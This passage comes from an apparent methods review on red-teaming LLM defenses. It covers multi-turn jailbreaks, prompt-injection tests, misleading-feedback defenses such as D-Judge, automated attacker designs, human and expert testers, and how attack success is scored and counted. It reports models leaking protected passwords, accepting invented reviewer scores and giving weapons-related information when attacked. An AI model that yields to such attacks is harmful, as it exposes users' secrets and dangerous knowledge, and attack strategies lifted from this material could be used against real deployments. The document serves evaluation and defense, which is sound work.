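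Jain and colleagues took the sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 or Gemini and replayed them against Opus, where they succeeded in 4 of 150 trials (2.7%). In a larger follow-up on the password scenario, however, live attackers got the password from Opus in 30 of 60 battles, from GPT-5.4 in six, and from Gemini in three. The replay and the follow-up cover different mixes of scenarios. The researchers also chose the password scenario because Opus had done badly on it, but a real attacker would concentrate on a target's weaknesses too.

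How well stored attacks transfer also depends on the model they were developed on. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but sequences that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Stored attacks developed on an easy target may therefore be a poor test of a harder one.

A developer who adds a filter to an existing model changes less than one who switches to another company's model, so more of the old attacks might still work. The choice of attacks can still mislead, however. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust later text that contradicted earlier text. Live attacks based on invented authority stopped working in two scenarios where they had won 23 of 90 battles. In the password scenario, attackers won 18 of 45 battles both before and after the change. A collection containing only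 fake-authority attacks would have made the added paragraph look like complete protection.

### Do long conversations matter in themselves?

The attackers in the main experiment improved over many attempts without ever holding a long conversation with the defender. So multi-turn attacks may work mainly because each turn gives the attacker another chance to learn, and the long conversation history may matter less.

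Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this by shortening attacks after the fact. They took a conversation that had reached a certain score at turn $j$, kept only the attacker's last $k$ messages, and sent those unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. If $v_j$ is the original score and $\tilde{v}_{j,k}$ the score of the shortened version, the effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that does about as well:

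$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small permitted drop in the score.

Wei and colleagues applied this to successful conversations of up to five turns from two attack programs. In conversations of three or more turns, the last 50% to 60% of the messages were enough on average. In a larger run with 111 successful five-turn conversations, the average was 51%. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks needed only the second message.

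Wei and colleagues stress that the attacker may still have needed the early turns to find the later messages. A pupil might need four turns to discover which question works, then give that question to a classmate, who needs only one. A monitor that looks for gradual escalation could catch the first pupil and miss the second, so its tests should include shortened attacks as well as complete ones.

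The study may underestimate how much conversation history an attack needs. Each shortened conversation was rerun with different random replies, so the shortest one that worked may have worked partly by luck. Wei and colleagues suggest that repeated replays would give a more reliable estimate. They also measured the score at a single point in the conversation, which does not suit tasks where the attacker collects the output in pieces. If an essay is spread evenly across ten replies, cutting the first five turns loses half of it.

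Some evidence also suggests that more turns help an attacker even when the attacker can't adapt to the replies. Song and colleagues compared their scripted conversations with single prompts aimed at the same kinds of goals, allowing one attempt for each. The conversations succeeded more often, and longer ones did better than shorter ones. Learning during the test can't explain this result, because the scripts were fixed. But the result may partly reflect that a different program wrote the single prompts and that the scripts had already worked on other models.

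Earlier turns can probably both make a later request more acceptable to the model and help the attacker learn what to ask. For a tester, this means that a limit on turns does not limit what the attacker can learn if they can open new conversations.

### Defenses that mislead the attacker

If attackers depend on feedback, a developer could try to give them bad feedback. Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *D-Judge*, built a defense on this idea. It targets automated attacks in which a second language model, the attacker's judge, scores each reply. D-Judge rewords the chatbot's replies so that they keep their meaning but seem more harmful to such a judge. Another model checks that the meaning has not changed. If $R$ is the rewording step, $J$ the attacker's judge and $U$ the step that writes the next message, the attack becomes

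$$s_t = J(R(r_t), g), \qquad q_{t+1} = U(q_t, R(r_t), s_t).$$

The score $s_t$ no longer tracks real progress, so the attack program may stop after a false success or build on a message that achieved nothing.

Gong and colleagues ran five multi-turn attack programs on 159 harmful goals with GPT-4o as the chatbot, then varied the attack that did best against D-Judge.

| Test | No defense | D-Judge |
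|---|---|---|
| Average of the five attacks | 58.3% | 8.6% |
| Best attack against D-Judge | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| Same attack, with a judge warned about rewording | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| Same attack, continuing after the top score | 73.0% | 30.8% |
| Same attack, with GPT-5.4 as judge and a different scoring scale | 65.2% | 34.8% |

The best of the ten published defenses in the comparison left an average attack success rate of 40.4%, so 8.6% looks like a large improvement. Scores for answers to harmless questions fell moderately, from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, but a language model did the grading, and D-Judge is designed to influence such models.

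The lower rows show how much of the protection depended on how the attacker behaved. When the program kept going after an apparent success, its success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. Gong and colleagues scored each attack by the chatbot's original reply at the point where the attack stopped, so an attack that stopped too early counted as a failure even if the next message would have worked. A person reading the replies would probably notice that the chatbot had not yet given the answer and would carry on.

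D-Judge also does not fix the chatbot's own weaknesses. It rewords answers without changing their meaning, so a harmful answer remains harmful. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the defense is unlikely to work against attackers who first prepare their messages on another model. In this respect, D-Judge resembles the image defenses that relied on gradient masking.

Two related defenses reply with harmless decoys. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes a system that detects when the model has refused and sends text that looks like a successful jailbreak, so that the attacker's program stops searching. *HoneyTrap* (2026) uses vague, technical-sounding replies to convince attackers that they are about to succeed. The first system replaces only refusals, so it does nothing about messages that the model answers in full. An innocent user whose question the model wrongly refused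 would receive convincing nonsense and might believe it.

Poor feedback still helps the defense somewhat because it makes the attacker's search longer, but how much it helps depends on how many messages the attacker can send. In the example with 1,024 variants, an attacker with no useful feedback and 1,000 messages would find the right variant 98% of the time. Real messages can vary in far more ways, so misleading feedback could stop many attackers who start from nothing, but it would not stop one who already has a message that works.

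### Testing whether the weakness is gone

A tester can separate the two effects by letting the attacker search where the defense doesn't alter the feedback. For D-Judge, that means attacking a copy of the chatbot without the rewording step, or a similar model, and saving the conversations that work. The tester then runs them on both the undefended copy and the full system, and has people read the replies. The undefended run is needed as a baseline because a successful attack doesn't always work again, even on the same model. In the replay experiment by Jain and colleagues, such attacks worked again only about two-thirds of the time. If the saved conversations succeed in 67% of trials without the defense and 65% with it, the defense has only hidden the signal. If the success rate falls to 10% with the defense, it does block attacks, at least in those conversations. Researchers used much the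 same method against the "Ensemble everything everywhere" image defense, preparing their pictures on a version without the masking rule.

The attacker should also attack the complete system using a signal that the defense does not control. A person could read the replies, or the program could continue past every apparent success and leave the checking until the end. A defense that reduces the underlying weakness should do well in both tests.

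CoER tries to change the model's behavior instead of the attacker's feedback. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues trained an agent against attackers that improved alongside it, and another version against fixed injections only. Training on fixed injections reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 13.1% to 5.0%, but attacks that adapted to the agent's behavior still succeeded 31.0% of the time, down from 41.3%. The full method reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to 0.2% and raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely under attack from 40% to 76%.

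This result is much better than one from stored attacks alone, because the attacker saw what the agent did and revised its injections in response. But Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used the same trained attacker against every version of the agent in that comparison. An attacker trained specifically against the finished agent might find weaknesses that this one missed.

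## Choosing the attackers, from language-model agents to people

The tutoring claim allows 1,000 messages for each of 100 goals, and the developer has to decide who will send them. A person writing one message a minute would need about 17 hours to send all the messages for one goal, and nearly 1,700 hours for all 100. A program can send that many unattended, but people have found attacks that programs missed, and a program can fail for reasons unrelated to the defense.

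### The parts of an automated attacker

In security research, a red team is a group of people who play the enemy in a test, and an automated red-teamer is a program that does the same job. Most automated red-teamers for chatbots run on language models. A planner picks the general approach, such as starting with questions about essay structure. A message writer turns the plan into something to send. A memory stores what the attacker has tried and how the target replied, and a judge rates how close each reply came to the goal. The program also needs a rule for when to continue, retry a message, start over or give up. Together these parts make up the attacker's method of choosing messages, written $\alpha$ earlier.

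Attack programs differ mainly in how they improve on a failed attempt. The simplest design is fixed escalation, in which the program always starts with harmless questions and moves toward the goal, writing each message after reading the last reply.

In a tree search, the attacker tries several possible next messages and continues only from those that the judge rates highest. This takes fewer messages when the attacker can rewind the conversation. The tutoring site doesn't allow rewinding, so comparing five messages at the tenth turn takes five conversations of ten turns each, or 50 messages. The same program could therefore look much weaker there than on a product that lets users edit earlier messages.

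An evolutionary search keeps a collection of complete attacks, uses a language model to write variations on the best ones, and discards the worst. Nasr and colleagues used this method in their tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacking model's weights after each batch of tries, making it more likely to write the kinds of messages that scored well. Nasr and colleagues used this method against RPO and Circuit Breakers, among other defenses. For each defense, they chose the method they expected to work best, so their results don't show which method is best in general.

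Other systems divide the work among cooperating agents, with one model planning while others write messages or repair the ones that failed.

### Comparing the parts under equal conditions

Developers usually publish an attack program as a package with its own budget and judge. If one package beats another, the reason could be better messages, more tries or a more lenient judge. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five programs from interchangeable parts to tell these explanations apart.

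They first ran each program on 159 harmful goals with its developers' settings, allowing up to 50 messages per goal. They then cut the limit to ten messages and did not allow restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5.

| Program | Design | Own budget, own judge | Ten messages, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Ten messages, three judges |
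|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | Messages planned in advance, with backtracking | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Planned series of growing requests | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | Cooperating agents | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | Several plans written in advance | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | Fixed escalation | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

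By their own reported success rates, Crescendo is the weakest of the five programs and Foot-in-the-Door the second strongest. With a common budget and stricter judging, Crescendo comes second and Foot-in-the-Door last. On the three other models tested, Crescendo comes first. A tester who chose an attacker by its published success rate could easily have picked the wrong one. Requiring three judges to agree may discard some real successes, so the last column probably understates how often the programs succeeded.

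Zhang and colleagues then replaced one part of Crescendo at a time with the corresponding part from another program. Replacing the message writer made the largest difference, and every replacement made the attack substantially worse. The rules for repairing failed messages and for deciding when to retry or start over mattered less, though good ones still helped.

They also tested whether an attacker needs a list of different strategies. Crescendo's writer used a single strategy with some randomness, so every run produced a different conversation, while X-Teaming's writer used a new strategy in each run. Crescendo's writer reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and X-Teaming's improved more slowly but reached about the same level. A tester with a small budget may do better to repeat one good strategy than to collect many.

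A program that combined Crescendo's writer with X-Teaming's other parts beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. Testers can therefore improve an attacker by combining existing parts. But Zhang and colleagues attacked models as their companies supplied them, with no added defenses. The ranking could change against the tutoring monitor, which reads whole conversations and might detect a steady escalation more easily than a single well-chosen request.

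### When the attacker is the problem

The model writing the attack messages may refuse because its developer trained it not to help with harmful requests. If the program sends the refusal to the target as though it were an attack, or records it as a failed attack, the defense gets credit for stopping an attack that never took place. The tester can catch this by logging refusals separately, and can then switch to a model that will write the attacks.

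An attacker can also get stuck on one idea. A program that rephrases the same request after every block may use all 1,000 messages on what amounts to one attack. Readers can't tell this from the number of messages in a report, but they can from a sample of the conversations. The choice of model matters too. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gained far more from earlier rounds than GPT-5.4 did.

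Other attackers, guided by a judge's scores, drift toward whatever replies that judge rates highly, including ones that sound harmful but contain nothing useful. Against GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door succeeded on 86.8% of goals according to its own judge, but on only 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Nasr and colleagues saw such replies fool automatic judges, which is one reason to check successes by hand. Using one judge to guide the attack and another to score the final result also helps, since the attacker can't tune its messages to a judge whose scores it never sees.

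Before testing a defense, a tester should run the attacker against the same model without the defense, using the same goals, budget and judge. Suppose a developer adds a monitor to GPT-5 and Foot-in-the-Door then succeeds 3% of the time, with ten messages per goal and three judges. That is weak evidence for the monitor, because the program succeeded only 7.6% of the time without one. An attacker that achieves 90 of the tutoring chatbot's 100 goals without the monitor and three with it gives much better evidence that the monitor has an effect.

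Passing this check shows that the attacker works, but the attacker may still be badly suited to the defense. For example, the gradient attack on the perplexity filter was already strong before Zhan and colleagues adapted it, but the adapted version succeeded far more often.

### Can a machine do the adapting?

A language model can read code, make guesses and revise an attack, so it can attempt work that Tramèr and colleagues thought only people could do. After breaking thirteen image defenses in 2020, they wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. For each defense, they had read the paper and the code, guessed why the developers' test might have missed something, tried the guess out and revised the attack. AutoAttack, which runs the same attacks on every defense, got weaker results, which supports their view that attacks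 need to be tailored to each defense.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could attack image defenses. It included 75 implementations, 51 from ordinary research code and 24 tidy versions written for a self-study course. An agent received a defense's code and 1,000 images, which it could alter within a fixed limit. It succeeded if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images was less than half its accuracy on the originals.

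The best agent on research code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 research defenses (21%) and 13 of the 24 course exercises. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 18 of the exercises but only 13% of the research defenses. Agents designed for general programming work broke none.

The researchers had divided the job into four steps, which shows where the best agent failed on the research code.

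| Step | Defenses for which the agent completed it |
|---|---|
| Run the defense in a standard form | 31 of 51 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 of 51 |
| Make a successful attack with one step along the gradient | 13 of 51 |
| Extend this to a full attack with many steps | 11 of 51 |

Many of these failures were ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of one software library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. In later failures, when a defense hid its gradient, the agent could often compute a gradient and follow it, but it never worked out how to recover a useful signal. Athalye and colleagues had done that diagnosis by hand in 2018. So in March 2025 the agent could apply a standard attack to unfamiliar code but could rarely adapt one. Giving it the published paper that had broken a defense did not help much.

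The results improved within months. In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defenses, and that several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Opus 4 broke only slightly more of the exercises than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79% to 75%), but more than twice as many of the research defenses. A tester who tried the agents only on the exercises would have missed most of the difference.

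Stronger models have appeared since, and today's agents probably do better. Some of the unbroken defenses may also be good enough that no attack could halve their accuracy. *Claudini* (2026) reports that coding agents also devised algorithms for attacking language models, and that these outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed program can test every defense properly, but their statement is out of date if it means that only people can fit an attack to a defense. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* had two advantages: they could read the defense's code and measure exactly how well each attack worked. An outsider attacking the tutoring chatbot has neither advantage, but the developer can give a testing agent both. The agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense in the first version of the benchmark, so developers have little excuse for leaving this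 test out. However, an agent may fail to break a defense only because it could not get the code to run.

### Human testers at Scale AI

Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, examined how well defenses held up against people in ordinary conversations (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). Most of the testers had worked on at least three pre-release tests of leading models. They saw only a chat window, where they could talk for as long as they liked and choose among three settings for how random the replies were.

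Testers attacked four defenses, all built on Llama 3 8B, with 240 harmful goals for each. One tester had 30 minutes to achieve a goal. If the attempt was only partly successful, a second tester started again without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer then checked each claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, another tester could try. GPT-4o screened the successes that reviewers had approved.

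The human testers succeeded on more than 70% of the goals against defenses for which the reported success rates of automated attacks were in single digits. Against Cygnet, a closed defense, they succeeded on 70.4% of the goals, although its developers had reported that every attack failed. For the three open defenses, the researchers also ran six automated attacks and counted a goal as achieved if any of the six succeeded. The testers' success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than these combined rates. A successful attack by the testers took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense, and about 92% of their successes needed more than one turn.

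The human attackers had several advantages over the automated attacks, which could send only one message per try. Few multi-turn attack programs existed at the time. The researchers also ran the automated attacks at their default settings, the kind of unadapted test that the image researchers had warned against. The gap therefore reflects the benefits of conversation and adaptation as well as human ingenuity, and the researchers advised caution in comparing the two sets of figures.

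Even so, automated results were a poor guide to which defense people would find harder to break. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than RR, one of the open defenses, but human testers had more success against Cygnet.

Experience with jailbreaks also had limits. In a separate experiment, the testers tried to recover biological knowledge that developers had attempted to remove from a model. None had technical experience in biosecurity, and they found the 30-minute limit too short. The researchers dropped it and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work on 43 questions, more than five hours each. The testers still beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points, but they succeeded less often than against any of the four other defenses. Li, Han and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs to know the subject to recover highly technical knowledge.

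### Five hundred people against a search program

Nasr and colleagues included human attackers in their study of twelve defenses by holding an online competition with more than 500 participants. The participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of scenarios and defenses, at least one participant succeeded in every case, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% and the fixed attack in none.

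People had the better record even though they received only limited information about the defenses and limited feedback. But the comparison pits a crowd against one program. If 500 people each tried a scenario once, and each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

The 100% is therefore the right figure for estimating the worst case, since one person who finds a way through can share it. We can't tell from it whether a typical participant was better than the program, or what a program could have done with as many varied tries as the crowd made.

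The 69% figure shows the risk of relying on automation alone, because in nearly a third of these cases the program would have made a breakable defense look safe. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers who propose a defense to spend time attacking it by hand, since they often know best where it is weak. They also ask these researchers to release the code and a simple way for others to try the defense. They recommend that AI companies give human testers the details of every defense in the system, which the competition's participants did not have.

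The competition took place in 2025, and stronger attacking models may have narrowed the gap since. Given the finding, though, anyone who wants to replace human attackers altogether still has to show that models can do as well.

### Cisco's tests of commercial models

In May 2026, the network company Cisco published *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a test of 15 closed models from five companies. Conley and Chang compared single stored prompts with conversations in which the attacker could adapt from turn to turn. They reached the models through programming interfaces, without the filters and instructions that a finished product might add. The table gives the success rates for six models.

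| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

The first two models performed almost identically on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against the other model. One setting halved Grok's multi-turn attack success rate. The type of strategy mattered much less on average. Across all the models, the five types of multi-turn strategy succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time.

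Nova 2 Lite was one of three Amazon models that did better in conversation. Since allowing more turns can't lower the worst case, the multi-turn attacks on that model must have been a weaker or different set. The two columns also don't measure success on quite the same scale, because Conley and Chang chose their stored prompts partly because those prompts worked well, and counted about five attacks in each conversation. The table is good evidence that single-prompt tests can miss serious weaknesses, but it is less useful for working out how much the extra turns added.

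A second Cisco test drew more attention that July. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversations, so even short conversations are worth testing. The headline also gives an 88% success rate, but that matches the figure for Grok in the May report, which covered many kinds of harm. It shouldn't be read as the rate at which the three chatbots gave out information about weapons.

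### Experts, bounties and testing by laboratories

A tester who gets a chatbot to discuss a pathogen may not be able to tell whether the answer would work, so AI companies hire specialists. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) describes how one company hired David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. The chatbot told him how to plan a massacre. A specialist like Relman can ask better questions and recognize a dangerous answer, which Scale AI's testers could not easily do in biology.

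A bounty brings in people whom the company would not have thought to hire, and the company pays only for results. But an unclaimed prize is hard to interpret, because participants decide how long to try and many may give up quickly if the prize looks out of reach. Anthropic's bounty program for its classifiers, mentioned earlier, missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts found, so the large number of queries was a poor measure of how hard the program had tested the system.

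The rules also steer people toward universal jailbreaks. Both that program and OpenAI's biology bounty sought a single method that would work on every question, which leaves narrower methods largely unexplored. The distinction became important in June 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model. The company classed the jailbreak that had prompted a response from the US government as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The two claims are consistent, but a narrow jailbreak may be all that an attacker needs.

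Automated attacks can cover more goals than human testers can. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two of Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful goals with four families of automated attack, and three judge models voted on every apparent success. At Scale AI's rate of 30 minutes per goal, one pass by human testers would take more than 3,900 hours. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Static attacks that disguised a request almost never worked, so a developer who tested these models only with them would have found almost no failures. Most of the successful attacks came from programs that kept revising their messages.

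Companies are also using stronger models as attackers. In November 2026, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced that Cisco would use Mythos in the security product it sells to other businesses. If such tools become common, developers' automated tests may soon be much closer to the attacks a well-equipped attacker could run, although the same models could also help attackers.

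### When each attacker is worth its cost

One success within the threat model can refute a claim, so it makes sense to start with stored attacks, which take the least effort. An automated attacker that reads replies should come next. It is worth rerunning whenever the developer changes the model, the monitor or its prompt, because a human attacker would have to redo the work each time. It is also the only practical way to cover thousands of goals or use up a budget as large as the tutoring claim's.

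A coding agent is worth its small cost when the defense has code to read and produces a measurable signal, such as a monitor's internal score. It is mainly useful for quickly finding out whether a defense fails for a reason nobody thought to check. If a software problem stops the agent, a person can fix the problem and let the agent continue.

It is worth paying human testers once the automated attacks stop succeeding, because a claim based only on that failure would have been wrong in 31% of the cases that Nasr and colleagues selected. For the tutoring chatbot, one experienced tester spending up to 30 minutes on each of the 100 goals would need at most 50 hours. The tester should know how the monitor works and see what the automated attacker has already tried. If a trick works for one goal, the automated attacker can then try variations of it on the other 99.

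Subject experts and public bounties cost more and take longer to organize. They make little sense for a product whose worst failure is writing a student's essay, where any teacher could judge the results. They are easier to justify when a single correct answer could do great harm, when only a specialist could recognize that answer, or when the system will face attackers with months to work on it.

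## Counting attempts, scoring success and reporting uncertainty

After the attackers finish, the developer has thousands of conversations and must reduce them to one number to compare with the claim. That number can vary widely depending on how the developer counts attempts and who judges them.

### Success depends on the budget

Suppose that each conversation with the tutoring chatbot gives a pupil a 3% chance of getting a particular essay, regardless of what happened in earlier conversations. If $p$ is that chance, the chance of at least one success in $K$ conversations is

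$$P(K) = 1 - (1-p)^K.$$

If each conversation has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 50 conversations the claim allows will succeed is $1 - 0.97^{50}$, or about 78%. For the same defense, a tester who tried each goal once would report a success rate near 3%, while one who used the whole budget would report about 78%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from the replies has a better chance on the fortieth try than on the first, while one who keeps rephrasing a blocked request may have a worse one. Goals also differ in difficulty. If an attacker achieves three goals on every attempt and the other 97 on none, the average success rate is 3%, but 50 attempts at each goal still achieve only three goals. If attempts are independent, the expected share of goals achieved in 50 attempts at that average rate is at most 78%, and any differences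 between goals lower it. The tester therefore needs to record successes for each goal separately.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use such records to predict what a larger budget would achieve. They assume that the goals' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If attackers achieve a share $S_n$ of the goals within $n$ attempts, the share they would achieve within a larger number $N$ is roughly

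$$S_N \approx 1 - (1 - S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The tester estimates $\alpha$ from the number of successes on each goal. $\alpha$ is small when many goals are very hard to achieve. If attacks succeed on 60% of goals within 100 attempts, the formula predicts success on 84% within 1,000 attempts for $\alpha = 0.4$, but only 68% for $\alpha = 0.1$. In experiments, predictions from 100 attempts differed from the measured success rate at 1,000 by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method.

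The method assumes that the chance of achieving a goal stays the same from one attempt to the next, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. The beta distribution can also be the wrong shape. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a poor fit for its own attack, which achieved some goals on nearly every try but many others not once in 100 tries.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the budget. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and found that the one that was weaker after a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one attack led another by 32 points, but trailed it by 50 after they changed how many replies each could collect and how one of them organized its search.

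If the success rate is still rising when the test stops, as it was in the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, nobody knows where it would have leveled off. A rate that has leveled off is more reassuring, but it may only mean that this attacker had no new approaches left to try. The tutoring claim covers only 50 conversations per goal, but the site lets pupils open more. The developer should therefore publish the success rate at each number of conversations up to 50, so that readers can see whether it was still rising at the end.

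### Counting a goal as broken if any attack breaks it

An attacker whose first method fails can try another, and only one has to work. If one tester gets the chatbot to write an essay on *Hamlet* and another doesn't, the chatbot can still be made to write it. The average of the two testers' success rates describes how well a typical tester does, but it is a poor measure of the worst case.

In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) use "union coverage" to mean the share of goals that at least one attack achieves. They ran two attack programs on 100 harmful goals, one program in nine settings and the other in 36, and compared the best single setting with all the settings combined.

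| Program | Model | Best single setting | Any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (9 settings) | Mistral 7B | 69% | 88% |
| First (9 settings) | Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 93% |
| Second (36 settings) | Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 85% |
| Second (36 settings) | Mistral 7B | 81% | 100% |
| Second (36 settings) | Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 43% |

The gaps run from 18 to 33 percentage points. On Llama, a developer who tested only the best setting would have missed more than half of the goals the program could achieve. But the last column also reflects many more tries. Maple and colleagues did not run the best setting 36 times for comparison, so some of each gap may come from repetition rather than variety.

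Jain and colleagues pooled the results of their three attacking models, which together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, with three times the budget. No two attackers wrote exactly the same successful input, so the pooled figure is the sum of the three separate counts and is not strong evidence that using varied attackers helps. Their detailed results also let us count the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, and by that count the benefit is smaller. Each best-attacker column uses the attacker that did best on that measure.

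| Defender | Successful inputs, best attacker | Successful inputs, all three | Scenarios broken, best attacker | Scenarios broken, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 25 | 7 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 | 8 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 53 | 9 of 21 | 12 of 21 |

Against Opus, the two weaker attackers broke only scenarios that the strongest had also broken, but against Gemini they broke three that it had not. A second attacker is most useful when it works differently from the first, and a tester can't tell in advance whether it will.

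Counting by scenario also makes the defenders look much weaker. Opus lost 7.9% of its battles, but it lost at least once in a third of the scenarios. The two figures are 9.5% and 43% for GPT-5.4, and 16.8% and 57% for Gemini. The scenario figure matters more for protecting a password, because a single leak exposes it.

### How an average hides opposite weaknesses

Jain and colleagues' larger follow-up on the password scenario also covered the conference-paper scenario, in which attackers made up reviewers' scores. The table gives the attackers' wins against each defender, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

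| Scenario | Opus | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 30 of 60 (38–62%) | 6 of 60 (5–20%) | 3 of 60 (2–14%) |
| Conference papers | 0 of 60 (0–6%) | 1 of 60 (0–9%) | 26 of 60 (32–56%) |
| Average of the two | 25% | 6% | 24% |

Attackers got the password from Opus half the time but almost never fooled it with invented scores. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, so the two models look equally safe on average. A company that wants a programming assistant should choose a different model from a conference that wants help with reviews, and neither can make that choice from the average.

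The researchers chose these scenarios because the first experiment had shown the contrast there. The contrast appeared again in separate battles, so it wasn't a chance result of the first run. The exact rates still depend on the attacker. In another 60 battles per defender with Opus as the only attacker, Gemini accepted the invented scores 78% of the time.

### Rules, people and models as judges

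All of these counts depend on which judge scores the replies. In the experiment where Nguyen and colleagues repeated each request 100 times, they used several judges. A language model found at least one success for half of the requests, a trained classifier for 80%, and a rule that looked only for standard refusal phrases for all of them. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%.

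The refusal rule did worst on a group of attacks that translated requests into less common languages. Their success rate was 96.0% under the refusal rule, the highest of the eight attacks in the study, but 2.7% when scored by the language model, the lowest. For one target model, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

Rules work better when success means something definite, such as a password appearing in the output, but they still need checking. Jain and colleagues wrote a separate check for each scenario. One check skipped text that looked like a refusal. A word it used to recognize refusals was also part of the email address the model was supposed to protect, so the check could miss a real leak. Another check counted any approval of the attacker's code as a success, even if the attacker had fixed the code first.

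People usually provide the standard for the other judges, though they don't always agree among themselves. Different studies may also give them different definitions of success. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, told their labelers to count a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its information was wrong or incomplete. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, required a complete, clear and relevant answer. Half of a working set of instructions would therefore count as a success only under the first definition. For attacks with several turns, Huang and colleagues judged only the final reply, as was common in the studies they surveyed, so they would have missed an essay that an attacker collected in pieces over several replies.

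Language models and trained classifiers can judge thousands of replies cheaply. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on two sets of replies that people had labeled, one of 400 replies that included refusals and one of 330 without refusals. JADES, which divides a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each, was the most accurate on both sets, at 92.3% and 95.2%. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, came second with 89.5% and 93.0%.

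The JailbreakBench judge, which uses a language model to give one overall verdict, did noticeably worse. On the second set, it was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it labeled successful were actually successful. Most replies in that set were failures, so a judge could have high accuracy just by often labeling replies as failures.

The rankings should generalize better than the exact percentages. Mu used the same language model inside every judge that needed one, so the results don't show how each judge performs as its developers released it. For instance, Huang and colleagues had reported 97.3% accuracy for their own judge on the second set, which they had built, but it did worse than JADES in Mu's test. JADES's developers had built the first set, but this is unlikely to explain its lead, since JADES also scored highest on the second.

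### When the search exploits the judge's mistakes

Even an accurate judge can fail badly when it gets many chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a judge wrongly reports success on 1% of failed attempts. If its mistakes are independent, then over 50 attempts it will wrongly mark a goal as broken with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%.$$

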